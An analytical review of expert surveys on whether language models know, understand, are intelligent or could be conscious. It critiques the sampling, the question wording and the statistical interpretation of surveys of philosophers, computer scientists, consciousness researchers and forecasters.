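Fierro and colleagues recruited 105 people through mailing lists and their own contacts at other universities. About 53 considered themselves primarily philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Most of the others identified as neither. The computer scientists generally claimed a better understanding of language models, and the philosophers a better understanding of epistemology, the study of knowledge.

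Respondents read a made-up story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what it takes to know this, one for each definition, from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement, and gives the shares that Fierro and colleagues report.

| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
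|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Unanalysable | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Supports correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The finding that 84% rejected the view that knowledge is unanalysable looks wrong. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 31% of 1,025 philosophers accepted or leaned towards that view, compared with 24% for justified true belief. The most likely explanation is that the statement about *Hamlet* did not express Williamson's view in a form its supporters would recognise, since having something in a "knowledge bank" sounds more like a theory of how information is stored.

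After rating the definitions, respondents said whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory. They could also answer that the question was too unclear, that there is no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided. The last column of the table gives the remaining responses.

| Question | Group | Yes | No | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 35% |
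| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 35% |
| Can they have it in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% | 24% |

Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. The question also covered animals, so some of those who thought non-human entities can know things may have had animals in mind rather than machines.

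Across the two groups that Fierro and colleagues surveyed, only about 34 of 91 respondents (37%) said that models could have knowledge even in theory. More philosophers said no than yes, and the largest share of philosophers said neither. The paper's conclusion that scholars see language models as having the potential to know "in some sense" is therefore too generous.

### Do different definitions explain the disagreement?

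Fierro and colleagues suggest that philosophers and computer scientists disagree about models because they hold slightly different definitions of knowledge. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) similarly argues that people make contradictory claims about language models because they have different notions of intelligence and knowledge.

Some of the ratings support this. Computer scientists tended to accept that knowledge is true belief, while philosophers tended to reject it. Computer scientists were also less opposed to the prediction definition. Someone who thinks a confident, correct answer is enough for knowledge can easily say that a language model knows Berlin is the capital of Germany. The survey did not tell respondents about the demanding consistency requirement that Llama 3 failed, so the computer scientists who agreed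 were probably endorsing this easier version.

But philosophers and computer scientists largely agreed about the other definitions. Majorities of both favoured intellectual virtue. A clear majority of computer scientists also agreed with justified true belief, and more philosophers agreed with it than disagreed. Yet computer scientists were three times as likely as philosophers to say that models know things now, which suggests that people's definitions of knowledge don't settle whether they think models have it.

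The best test would compare philosophers and computer scientists who rated the definitions the same way. Fierro and colleagues published only group totals, but these allow a rough check on the true-belief definition, where the groups differed most clearly. Suppose that only people who agreed that knowledge is true belief said models know things now. Then about 65% of the computer scientists who agreed with the definition said yes (34 divided by 52). If philosophers who agreed with it said yes at the same rate, only 17% of philosophers can have agreed with it, because 65% of 17% is 11%, the share of philosophers who said yes. Since 49% disagreed, the remaining third would have to have chosen the midpoint. That is possible, but if even a few people who rejected the definition said yes, the 17% would have to be lower still. Differences over true belief probably explain only part of the gap.

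The difference in answers to the two questions about models also counts against a purely definitional explanation. The share saying yes was 13 points higher among philosophers and 21 points higher among computer scientists when the question was about what models could know in theory rather than what they know now. People are unlikely to have changed their definition of knowledge between questions. Those who changed their answer must have thought that present models lack something a future model could have.

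It is also unclear whether respondents applied their preferred definitions to models. They rated the definitions for a case of human knowledge, and 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists said that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans. For example, a computer scientist could require justification from a person who claims to know who wrote *Hamlet*, but only correct answers from a machine.

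Two people can also share a definition of knowledge and disagree about whether a model satisfies it. If both think that knowledge requires aiming at the truth, one may think that a model trained to predict text aims only at likely words, while the other thinks that later training to answer correctly makes it aim at the truth. If both require justification, they may disagree about whether Llama 3's explanation of why platypuses are mammals counts as its justification or is just more text, with no bearing on why the model answered yes.

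The groups may also have had different kinds of knowledge in mind. *From task structures to world models* (2023) grants that language models have "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to do certain things. It distinguishes this from "worldly" knowledge, which depends on an internal model of the world, and asks how much worldly knowledge a language model's abilities involve. A computer scientist used to measuring what systems can do might say that models know things, meaning instrumental knowledge, while a philosopher thinking of worldly knowledge might say they don't. They would then be using "know" differently, as Fierro and colleagues suspect, but the five definitions in that study might not be enough to show this.

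### How much 38 people can show

The 34% of computer scientists who said that models now know things were 13 people. If four of the computer scientists had answered differently, the figure could have been as low as 24% or as high as 45%.

The formula used for the NLP survey gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 38) ≈ 0.15

or 15 points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 49%. The 55% who thought that models could know things in theory has a range of 39% to 71%, which means that this survey cannot establish that most computer scientists think so. For the philosophers, the 11% could be off by about 8 points and the 24% by about 12.

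The gap between the groups is 23 points on what models know now, with a range of roughly 6 to 40, and 31 points on what they could know in theory, with a range of roughly 11 to 51. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced either gap, but the true differences could be modest or very large.

The same uncertainty affects the ratings of the definitions. Philosophers were 5 points more likely than computer scientists to favour the intellectual virtue definition, but the true difference could be as much as 25 points in that direction or 15 in the other. The two groups may therefore agree about knowledge less than their ratings suggest, which would make the explanation that Fierro and colleagues prefer more plausible.

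All these ranges assume random samples, but neither group was randomly sampled. The survey's response rate is also unknown. Several members of the team work at a centre for philosophy and AI in Copenhagen, so the philosophers they could reach may have been unusually interested in AI. Such philosophers could be more open than others to the idea that models know things, or more familiar with the arguments against it.

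## Researchers on intelligence, and whether opinion on understanding has shifted since 2022

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Højer and colleagues asked researchers in several fields what they mean by "intelligence" and whether current language models have it. The survey included language understanding as one of thirteen possible components of intelligence. The team inferred from the answers on that item that opinion on machine understanding had changed since the 2022 NLP survey. The evidence for that change is weak, though the survey is useful evidence of how researchers think about intelligence.

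### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

*Survey* (2024) recruited participants through mailing lists in neuroscience, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Heinrich, the team member who invited the neuroscience list, complained that papers rarely specify what "intelligence" means and that researchers often talk past each other as a result. Of the 303 people who completed the questionnaire, 240 worked or studied in academia, and most worked in north-western Europe or North America.

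Højer and colleagues started from about 70 definitions of intelligence that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected in 2007 from psychology, dictionaries and AI research. Because 70 definitions were too many for a questionnaire, they looked for recurring ideas, consulted other literature, and settled on ten criteria with a short definition of each. Reasoning, for example, meant logical inference. They added language understanding, creativity and consciousness without definitions and told respondents to use their own. Because these three terms had no clear definition, the team reported them in an appendix instead of the main analysis.

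Respondents ticked every criterion relevant to their own use of "intelligence", then went through the same list again and ticked those that current systems such as ChatGPT lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
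| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

Højer and colleagues see a high degree of consensus on generalization, adaptability and reasoning, but the consensus is looser than it sounds. Respondents could tick as many criteria as they liked, and judging by the percentages, the average respondent ticked about eight of the thirteen. A tick meant only that a criterion was relevant, not that a system must meet it to be intelligent. Two of the top three criteria are also nearly the same. Generalization meant successfully handling new types of data and situations, while adaptability meant making sense of new environments or handling new tasks. People who ticked one tended to tick the other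 (a correlation of 0.45, the strongest between any two criteria).

One respondent called the notion of intelligence "deeply problematic", with origins in eugenics and racism, and complained of having ticked some criteria "under duress" because the form did not allow ticking none. Another 86 people started the questionnaire without finishing it, and many of them stopped just after the opening questions about themselves. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence". That may be right, but people abandon online questionnaires for many reasons, and this was the point where the questions began to take effort.

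### Verdicts on current and future models

About 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and 71% disagreed. Only 3% strongly agreed, while 31% strongly disagreed. The margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way, too small to account for the majority. The split varied with respondents' field, career stage and research goals.

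About 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. The question was awkwardly worded. It asked whether future systems would satisfy respondents' criteria if current ones did not, yet nearly everyone answered it, including most of those who had just said that current systems are intelligent. If all of these people said yes again, only about 15% of those who denied that current models are intelligent expected future ones to be. Most sceptics therefore probably thought the technology itself was unsuitable.

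Højer and colleagues also listed nine kinds of living things and machines and asked which were intelligent. Nearly everyone ticked humans, and cats and ants each got more ticks than any machine. Language-model chatbots came next, slightly ahead of autonomous agents based on the same models, and both ranked above amoebas.

The ranking is based on how many respondents would call each thing "intelligent", so ChatGPT's place below ants doesn't show that researchers think it is less intelligent than an ant. If a few respondents reserved the word for living things and the rest applied it to both, ants would rank higher even if the rest all thought chatbots were cleverer.

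Researchers also disagree about whether ants and chatbots can be compared on a single scale of intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2026), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish two conceptions that mostly go unstated in AI research. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that one could measure in any system. Pluralists hold that it is a variety of capacities that depend on context, so a pluralist would expect an ant to do better than a chatbot at some things and much worse at others. One respondent to the Højer survey gave an answer that did not fit its four-point scale, writing that language models comprehend language better than any previous system but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent.

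Of the respondents, 62% said that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Respondents generally rejected IQ tests, professional exams, the Turing test and the large benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Among the tests, those of generalization, which give a system problems unlike those in its training data, had the most support, at 37%. Since 62% accepted no test, it seems that nearly everyone who accepted any test accepted this kind.

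### Whether scaling current methods is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, found similar doubts about where the technology is heading when it surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from people in academia. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey's best-known result, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

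The 76% probably covers only some of the 475 respondents, who chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose AI with physical bodies, and 36% chose the gap between AI's reputation and its real abilities, the subject of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025). If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% comes from between 150 and 260 people who picked the topic because it interested them. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of only about seven points, so the weakness is self-selection rather than sample size.

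Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as 76% of 475 researchers doubting that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI. The figure of 475 is a more serious problem than the replacement of "current AI approaches" with language models, which does little harm because anyone who doubts that all the current approaches will be enough should also doubt that one of them will be.

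The AAAI poll is not about understanding. The NLP researchers who in 2022 were optimistic about understanding but doubtful about scaling could have joined the 76% without contradicting themselves.

The poll's questions on reasoning are closer to the subject. Of the roughly 260 people who answered them, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules. Language models instead learn their behaviour from data. Only 37% said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, a low figure that AAAI connects with the recent focus on the informal, plausible reasoning that language models produce. Many respondents therefore seem to have had a notion of reasoning loose enough to include language models, even if they expected human-level reasoning to need something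 more.

### The claim that opinion on understanding has moved

Only 36% of respondents to the Højer survey selected language understanding as something current models lack. This surprised Højer and colleagues because many respondents worked in NLP and computational linguistics, where numerous papers argue that models rely on surface patterns. They conclude that the number "indicates a change since 2022", when NLP researchers split evenly on whether a text-only model could understand language.

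If the other 64% believe that ChatGPT understands language, the change is larger than the team suggests, because the 2022 statement was only about what some model *could* do.

But the 64% only left a box blank. Some of them surely thought ChatGPT understands language. Others may have been unsure, thought it partly understands, or found the term too vague to use. The form had no box for any of these views.

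The answers about embodiment, which Højer and colleagues defined as being situated in a physical environment, show that a blank box is weak evidence that a respondent thought models met a criterion. ChatGPT has no body, so one would expect nearly everyone to tick embodiment as lacking, but 47% did not. The team calls this surprising but does not apply the same caution to blank boxes for understanding. If people who thought that models lacked understanding left its box blank just as often, the 36% who ticked it would represent about 68% who thought so (36 divided by 0.53). That is probably too high, because more people considered understanding relevant to intelligence than considered embodiment relevant, and people are more likely to think carefully about a criterion they care about.

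The wording gave respondents another reason to leave the box blank. They were asked which "criteria of intelligence" current systems lack, and 43% had just indicated that language understanding was not one of their criteria. If all of them skipped the item, the 36% who ticked it came entirely from the 57% who considered understanding relevant, and 63% of that group thought that models lacked it. This is also an extreme case, since at least 30% of respondents ticked embodiment as lacking without having called it relevant, which shows that many people did not restrict themselves to their own criteria.

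The true share of respondents who thought current models lack understanding could therefore be anywhere from 36% to the high 60s. In 2022, 49% rejected the text-only statement. That figure is well inside the range, so the new data are compatible with growing acceptance of machine understanding, growing scepticism, or no change.

The apparent change also depends on which 2022 statement is used as the baseline. By late 2024 ChatGPT ran on models trained on images and sound as well as text, so the 2022 statement about multimodal models is at least as good a match as the one about text-only models. In 2022, 33% rejected the multimodal statement, so the later 36% suggests hardly any movement. This comparison does not show that opinion stood still, however. Both baselines are imperfect because the 2022 statements were about what is possible, while the later question was about existing systems.

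The two surveys also reached different people. Unlike the 2022 team, Heinrich set no publication requirement in his invitation. His list and several of the others served neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, whose views the 2022 survey was not designed to measure. He ended his subject line by asking whether "intelligence" applies to ChatGPT, which would have appealed most to people who already had an opinion. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were probably more interested in intelligence than researchers in general were.

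The team has released its data, so anyone could repeat the comparison with only the respondents from NLP and computational linguistics. That would exclude the neuroscientists but would not show what the blank boxes meant.

The difference between 49% and 36% is 13 points, and the margin of error on a difference between two random samples of this size is about 8 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference could easily come from the questions or the people who answered them rather than a change in opinion.

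### What would show a real shift

The obvious way to test for a shift is to give the 2022 statements, with the same wording and four-point scale, to researchers who meet the same publication requirement. The team should recruit them through similar channels as far as possible, because people reached through Bluesky may hold different opinions from those reached through Twitter, even if nobody has changed their mind.

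Such a repeat could detect only fairly large shifts. With another 327 respondents, agreement with the text-only statement would have to rise from 51% to about 59% for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A bigger sample could detect smaller shifts, but only up to a limit set by the 2022 figure's margin of error, which no later survey can reduce.

A bigger sample is at least feasible. In June 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, including papers on computation and language, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey was about risks and benefits, but one respondent's greatest worry was people's inability to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". The analysis included only about 4% of the people contacted, so self-selection could distort even a sample of thousands.

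Surveying the same people again would be better. Many new researchers have joined the field since 2022, and if they are more willing to say that models understand, the average could rise without anyone changing their mind. Only repeated answers from the same people can distinguish changes in individual opinion from changes in the field's membership. They would also make smaller shifts detectable, because each person's second answer could be compared with their first.

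A repeat should also ask whether the best current models understand language, a question the NLP researchers were not asked in 2022, and include "no", "partly" and "unsure" among the answers. The answers could not measure change since 2022, but they would give later surveys a baseline for opinion about existing models. They would also show how many of the people who leave a box blank think that a chatbot understands what they type.

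## Philosophers and consciousness researchers on machine consciousness

A researcher can think that a chatbot understands what people type but has no experiences, so several teams have asked experts about machine consciousness directly. In 2020, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Among a group of consciousness researchers polled in 2018 and 2019, 67% thought that machines could be conscious. In 2025, a mixed group of experts gave a median estimate of 73% for the chance that someone will eventually create a conscious computer system. The teams asked different questions of different people, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

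### Consciousness without understanding, and the reverse

Most philosophers accept that a creature can be conscious without understanding language. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 84% accepted or leaned towards the view that some newborn babies are conscious, and 65% said the same of fish.

Understanding without consciousness is harder to find in nature, but many people who study consciousness accept something close to it. In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state of consciousness science* (2022), Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues asked which mental processes can happen unconsciously. At least 75% of respondents said that semantic processing, the processing of meaning, can. For example, a word shown too briefly for a person to notice may still help her recognise a related word. But only 32% said that thinking can happen unconsciously, so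 many respondents might doubt that anything could hold a whole conversation without being conscious.

Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature* in October, that intelligence is no guide to whether AI is conscious. They hold that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is very good at a difficult task, but because it doesn't chat, few people are tempted to think it feels anything.

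The neuroscientist Steve Fleming accepts the point about chatbots but disputes the sharp distinction between intelligence and consciousness. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), he objects that Seth and colleagues define intelligence as performing functions of any kind, so every ability a psychologist could measure counts as intelligence. Under that definition, no experiment on a machine could produce evidence that it is conscious. Studies of people have linked consciousness to particular functions, such as monitoring one's own thoughts and making information available to many parts of the brain at once. Fleming thinks researchers should investigate whether those functions require biology, rather than settle the matter by definition.

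His objection is good, but he doesn't address the article's other two arguments, that running the right program may not be enough for consciousness and that consciousness may depend on what a system is made of. Someone who accepts either argument can agree that a machine understands, plans and monitors itself but still deny that it has experiences.

### Philosophers in 2020

PhilPapers asked philosophers "for which groups are some members conscious?" and listed ten groups, which respondents judged separately. The question received answers from 1,092 people. As with the Chinese room question, a sixth of participants had to answer and the rest could choose to.

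| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% | 8% |
| Newborn babies | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% | 13% |
| Current AI systems | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Particles | 2% | 89% | 9% |

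About 5% neither accepted nor rejected consciousness even in adult humans. They probably objected to the question or left that row blank, rather than doubting that other people are conscious. Similar responses may account for about five percentage points of the last column in every row.

Future AI systems have the largest share in that column. Of the philosophers who did take a side on them, 59% said that some would be conscious. Only 27% of philosophers rejected that claim, so the 39% figure does not show that most reject machine consciousness. Accepting the claim was also a fairly strong position, because a philosopher could think that a conscious machine is possible and still doubt that anyone will ever build one. Rejecting it was stronger still, because that meant holding that no future AI system will ever be conscious.

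Future AI ranks between fish and flies by how many philosophers attribute any consciousness to it, not by how conscious they expect it to be. The ranking of ants and chatbots by intelligence works the same way.

Philosophers answered two years before ChatGPT's release, and most of them had probably never used GPT-3. The 3% figure is about the AI of that time, so it is weak evidence of what philosophers think of the chatbots of 2026, which counted as "future AI systems" in 2020. A philosopher who denied then that current systems were conscious, but now thinks a chatbot is, may have changed her mind only about how fast the technology would develop.

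PhilPapers also asked about theories of consciousness, and functionalism was the most popular, at 33%. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. Pain, for example, makes an animal withdraw from a flame and avoid it later. This view gives them a reason to expect that the right kind of machine would be conscious. Another 22% favoured dualism, and 13% favoured the identity theory, which holds that conscious states are identical to brain states.

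Even if every functionalist accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, about 6 of the 39 percentage points must have come from other philosophers. Some may have been dualists, since a dualist can hold that experience arises in any system with the right organisation, whether a brain or a computer.

Respondents were also asked whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced her brain; 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. These answers don't necessarily show stronger scepticism about machine consciousness, because a philosopher could think that the emulation would be conscious but would be a different person.

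### Consciousness scientists in 2018 and 2019

Francken and colleagues surveyed people at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, in Krakow in 2018 and in London, Ontario, in 2019. They advertised the survey on social media, with flyers and on slides during talks. They received 307 responses and excluded repeat responses and those from people who had attended neither conference or who said they did not study consciousness, which left 166. Most of the remaining respondents came from neuroscience, psychology or philosophy, and 39% were graduate students.

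About three quarters of the 166 respondents answered in 2018, and they made up about 37% of that year's attendees. That is much higher than the NLP survey's response rate of roughly 5%, although the 2019 respondents were only 16% of attendees. Attendees had also, in a sense, selected themselves by going to the conference, and Francken and colleagues say they have not established that attendees are typical of consciousness researchers in general.

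67% of respondents answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes" on a five-point scale when asked whether machines could have consciousness, with a margin of sampling error of about seven points. Francken and colleagues write that the majority believes machine consciousness "is or will be the case", which is a stronger claim than that machines *could* be conscious. "Could" is the safer reading because they use it both to introduce the question and to summarise the results.

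Francken and colleagues do not give the share for each answer, but most of the split can be estimated from the mean and standard deviation. On a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 5 ("definitely not"), the mean was 2.29 and the standard deviation 0.94. For these figures to fit with the 67% who said yes, roughly 16–19% must have answered "definitely yes" and about half "probably yes". Some 18–27% chose the midpoint, and at most about 15% said no. Most of the majority were therefore tentative, but firm opposition was rare. Francken and colleagues set the threshold for consensus at 75%, so they do not consider the machine question settled among their respondents.

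Junior and senior researchers gave similar answers about machines. The article does not compare neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers on the question, though the team has published its data.

Francken and colleagues compared views about machine consciousness with answers to ten other general questions and found a relationship with only one. People who thought that science could give a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness were somewhat more likely to say that machines could have it (a correlation of +0.28). If physics and biology can fully explain consciousness, it requires nothing that engineers couldn't supply. The correlation may be weak because someone can also believe that the full explanation will involve living cells, which would rule out computers.

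About 68% of respondents thought that an explanation of all the functions and behaviour of a conscious being would still leave something out, so at least a third must have believed both this and that machines could be conscious. The two beliefs are compatible, because a machine might have experience even if experience is more than function. Francken and colleagues add that their question about explanation was ambiguous, and that some respondents may have read it as asking whether consciousness has any use.

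The neuroscientist Anil Seth helped design this survey and later co-wrote the *Nature* article against AI consciousness. His doubts are compatible with the survey's result, because the respondents judged whether machines of any kind could be conscious, while the article is about AI that runs on silicon chips. A machine built partly from living tissue might be conscious even if AI on silicon chips cannot be.

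### Forecasts of digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, asking for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. It defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes brain simulations as well as AI.

The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics from philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola explains in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds* that the sample was mixed because few people study digital minds professionally.

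| Claim | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% | 86% |
| Someone will create one eventually | 73% | 71% |
| Someone will create one by 2025 | 4.5% | 8% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% | 26% |
| Someone will create one by 2040 | 40% | 40% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% | 49% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% | 63% |

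The most common answer to the question about possibility was 100%. Many participants were confident because they linked experience to how a system is organised. One argument for that link is a thought experiment in which chips that do exactly the same job replace a person's neurons one at a time. She behaves as before at every stage and insists that nothing has changed. If experience required living neurons, hers would have to fade or vanish during the process without her being able to notice or report it. People who find that unbelievable conclude that experience does not depend on what a system is made of. Sceptics among the participants replied that running the right computation is probably not enough for experience, or that experience may require a biological body or brain.

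The forecasts are lower than the estimate that digital minds are possible, partly because something could prevent people from creating one. Participants most often mentioned a catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI. A participant could therefore be certain that computers can be conscious and still put the chance of a digital mind by 2100 well below 100%.

Caviola and Saad also told participants to count a digital mind only if its capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly its life can go, is at least roughly that of a typical human. At least one participant gave lower estimates because of this rule, so the early forecasts are more conservative than they look. The rule does not require humanlike intelligence. Caviola told PRISM that a system could have a strong capacity for experience without being especially sophisticated.

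#### Who took part

Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by writing to authors who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that this probably overrepresented people who think digital minds are likely or important. A philosopher who considers the idea of digital minds confused is less likely to join such a network or spend time forecasting how many there will be.

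Opinion also varied between the groups. The median probability given to a digital mind by 2040 was 50% among AI experts, about the same among digital minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their figure is unreliable. The overall median of 40% depends on the mix of respondents, and would probably have been lower with more philosophers and fewer digital minds researchers.

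Participants also predicted their own group's median answer for 2040, much as the NLP researchers predicted one another's opinions. The AI experts guessed 32% on average, far below their group's actual median of 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. One is that people may hide their belief in early digital minds for fear of seeming unserious. Another is that participants were thinking of AI experts in general and did not allow for the greater enthusiasm of those who agreed to take part. If so, their guesses may be closer than the survey's result to what AI experts in general believe.

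### Why the figures differ

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers | Are some future AI systems conscious? | 39% of philosophers accept, 27% reject |
| Francken and colleagues | Could machines have consciousness? | 67% of consciousness researchers say yes |
| Caviola and Saad | How likely are digital minds to be possible in principle? | Median of 90% |
| Caviola and Saad | How likely is it that someone will ever create one? | Median of 73% |

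The PhilPapers survey and Francken and colleagues report shares of respondents, while Caviola and Saad report probabilities. If every expert thought there was a 40% chance of a conscious computer by 2040, the median forecast would be 40%, but a poll asking whether there will be one by then would record no yes votes, because every expert would think it more likely that there won't be.

Even specialists can confuse the share of researchers who expect AI consciousness with the probability that researchers assign to it. *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, states that 25% of 582 AI researchers expected AI consciousness within ten years, but 25% was the median probability that those researchers gave in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

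Of the 66 people in Caviola and Saad's survey who estimated the chance that someone will ever create a digital mind, 88% put it at 50% or higher. Though the comparison is rough, that is far above the 39% of philosophers who accepted consciousness in future AI, and also above the 59% among those who took a side. The broader definition of a digital mind, which includes brain simulations, may explain a little of the difference. The way Caviola and Saad recruited participants probably explains more, and four years of rapid progress in AI may also have raised expectations.

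The difference between philosophers (39%) and consciousness researchers (67%) is harder to explain. The two groups gave almost the same answers about fish (65% and 62%), worms (24% and 26%) and babies (84% and 80%), so consciousness researchers were not simply readier to attribute consciousness. Philosophers' reluctance to take sides does not explain the difference either, because it remains when everyone who took no side is left out, at 59% for philosophers and more than 80% for consciousness researchers.

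One likely cause is that consciousness researchers were asked whether machines could be conscious, while philosophers were asked whether some future AI systems will be. Caviola and Saad asked the same people both kinds of question, and the median was 90% for what is possible and 73% for what will happen. "Machines" is also a wider category than "AI systems". But consciousness researchers may also really be more optimistic about machines than philosophers are, perhaps because fewer of them are dualists. Separating these causes would require asking both groups both questions, which nobody seems to have done.

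One person's views could fit the results of all three surveys. A philosopher might be 90% sure that a computer could be conscious in principle, but put the chance that anyone will ever build a conscious computer at 50%, and the chance that it happens by 2040 at 20%. She would answer "probably yes" in the survey by Francken and colleagues. In the PhilPapers survey she would neither accept nor reject consciousness in future AI systems, so she would not be among the 39%. Caviola and Saad's survey would record all three probabilities.

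### The lack of a newer poll

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the PhilPapers question or the conference survey, so the best evidence about either profession still predates ChatGPT. In July 2024, the forum user sableye announced a new survey of experts, inspired by PhilPapers, on consciousness, moral status and the risks of creating AI that can suffer (*AI consciousness & moral status*, 2024). The organisers hoped to repeat it every year.

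No results seem to have come from the *AI Consciousness & Moral Status Survey (AI CoMS)*. Its page links to a ten-minute online form and includes a request to share it as widely as possible, in order to get a large and diverse sample. Any results would be hard to interpret as expert opinion, because an open form like this has no defined target population.

### Rating the evidence instead of voting

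In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), several of them at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also use experts. They break the question of whether AI is conscious into smaller questions and calculate a probability from the answers, rather than asking the experts the overall question directly.

They begin with 13 views of what consciousness depends on, which they call stances. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Others are informal, such as the view that something is probably conscious if it seems like a person to those who interact with it. They then list 20 general features that matter to at least one stance, such as intelligence, having a model of oneself, and similarity to living things. For each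 stance, they specify how strongly each feature counts for or against consciousness.

Finally, they link the features to 206 more specific indicators, such as whether the system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules and how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator. If they put one at 80%, it is present in about 80% of the computer simulations. Each simulation starts from a one-in-six probability that the system is conscious and revises it based on the indicators, separately for each stance. The team then averages the results across the stances.

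| System | Who rated the indicators | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2024 | 16 experts, only 6 of whom rated every indicator | 8% |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 47% |
| Humans | The team itself | 85% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | The team itself | 0.6% |

Shiller and colleagues say that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. Their main reason is that the result depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six, which they chose largely arbitrarily. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how heavily:

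odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

On the stance most favourable to language models, which treats complex cognition as a sign of consciousness, the probability rose from one in six to 57%. The evidence therefore multiplied the odds by about 6.6, from 0.2 to about 1.33. The final probability also depends on the starting one, and the ratings cannot determine which starting probability is right. The same evidence would move someone who started at 50% to about 87%, and someone who started at 1% to about 6%.

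The model gives an 85% chance that humans are conscious, which is clearly too low. That figure is based only on the indicators and leaves out the fact that people know from their own case that they are conscious. Since the model's figure for humans is wrong, its figures for chickens and language models could also be well off.

This division of work is sensible. The team recruited raters who know what the systems can do, and they can judge how well a language model solves puzzles without having any opinion about consciousness. But opinions about machine minds can still affect their answers on some indicators, such as whether the system systematically prefers certain activities. A rater who thinks that only conscious beings have real preferences will say no for a chatbot, whatever it does, and the team's model will then count that answer as evidence against consciousness. Shiller and colleagues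 acknowledge that some indicators depend on theory in this way. They also treat the indicators as more independent of one another than they are, so they may count the same evidence twice.

In a pilot study, the part of the project closest to an opinion poll, 13 experts on consciousness rated how plausible each stance is. Their ratings varied widely. When the team gave more weight to the stances the experts found more plausible, the figure for language models stayed at 8% and the figure for chickens rose only to 49%.

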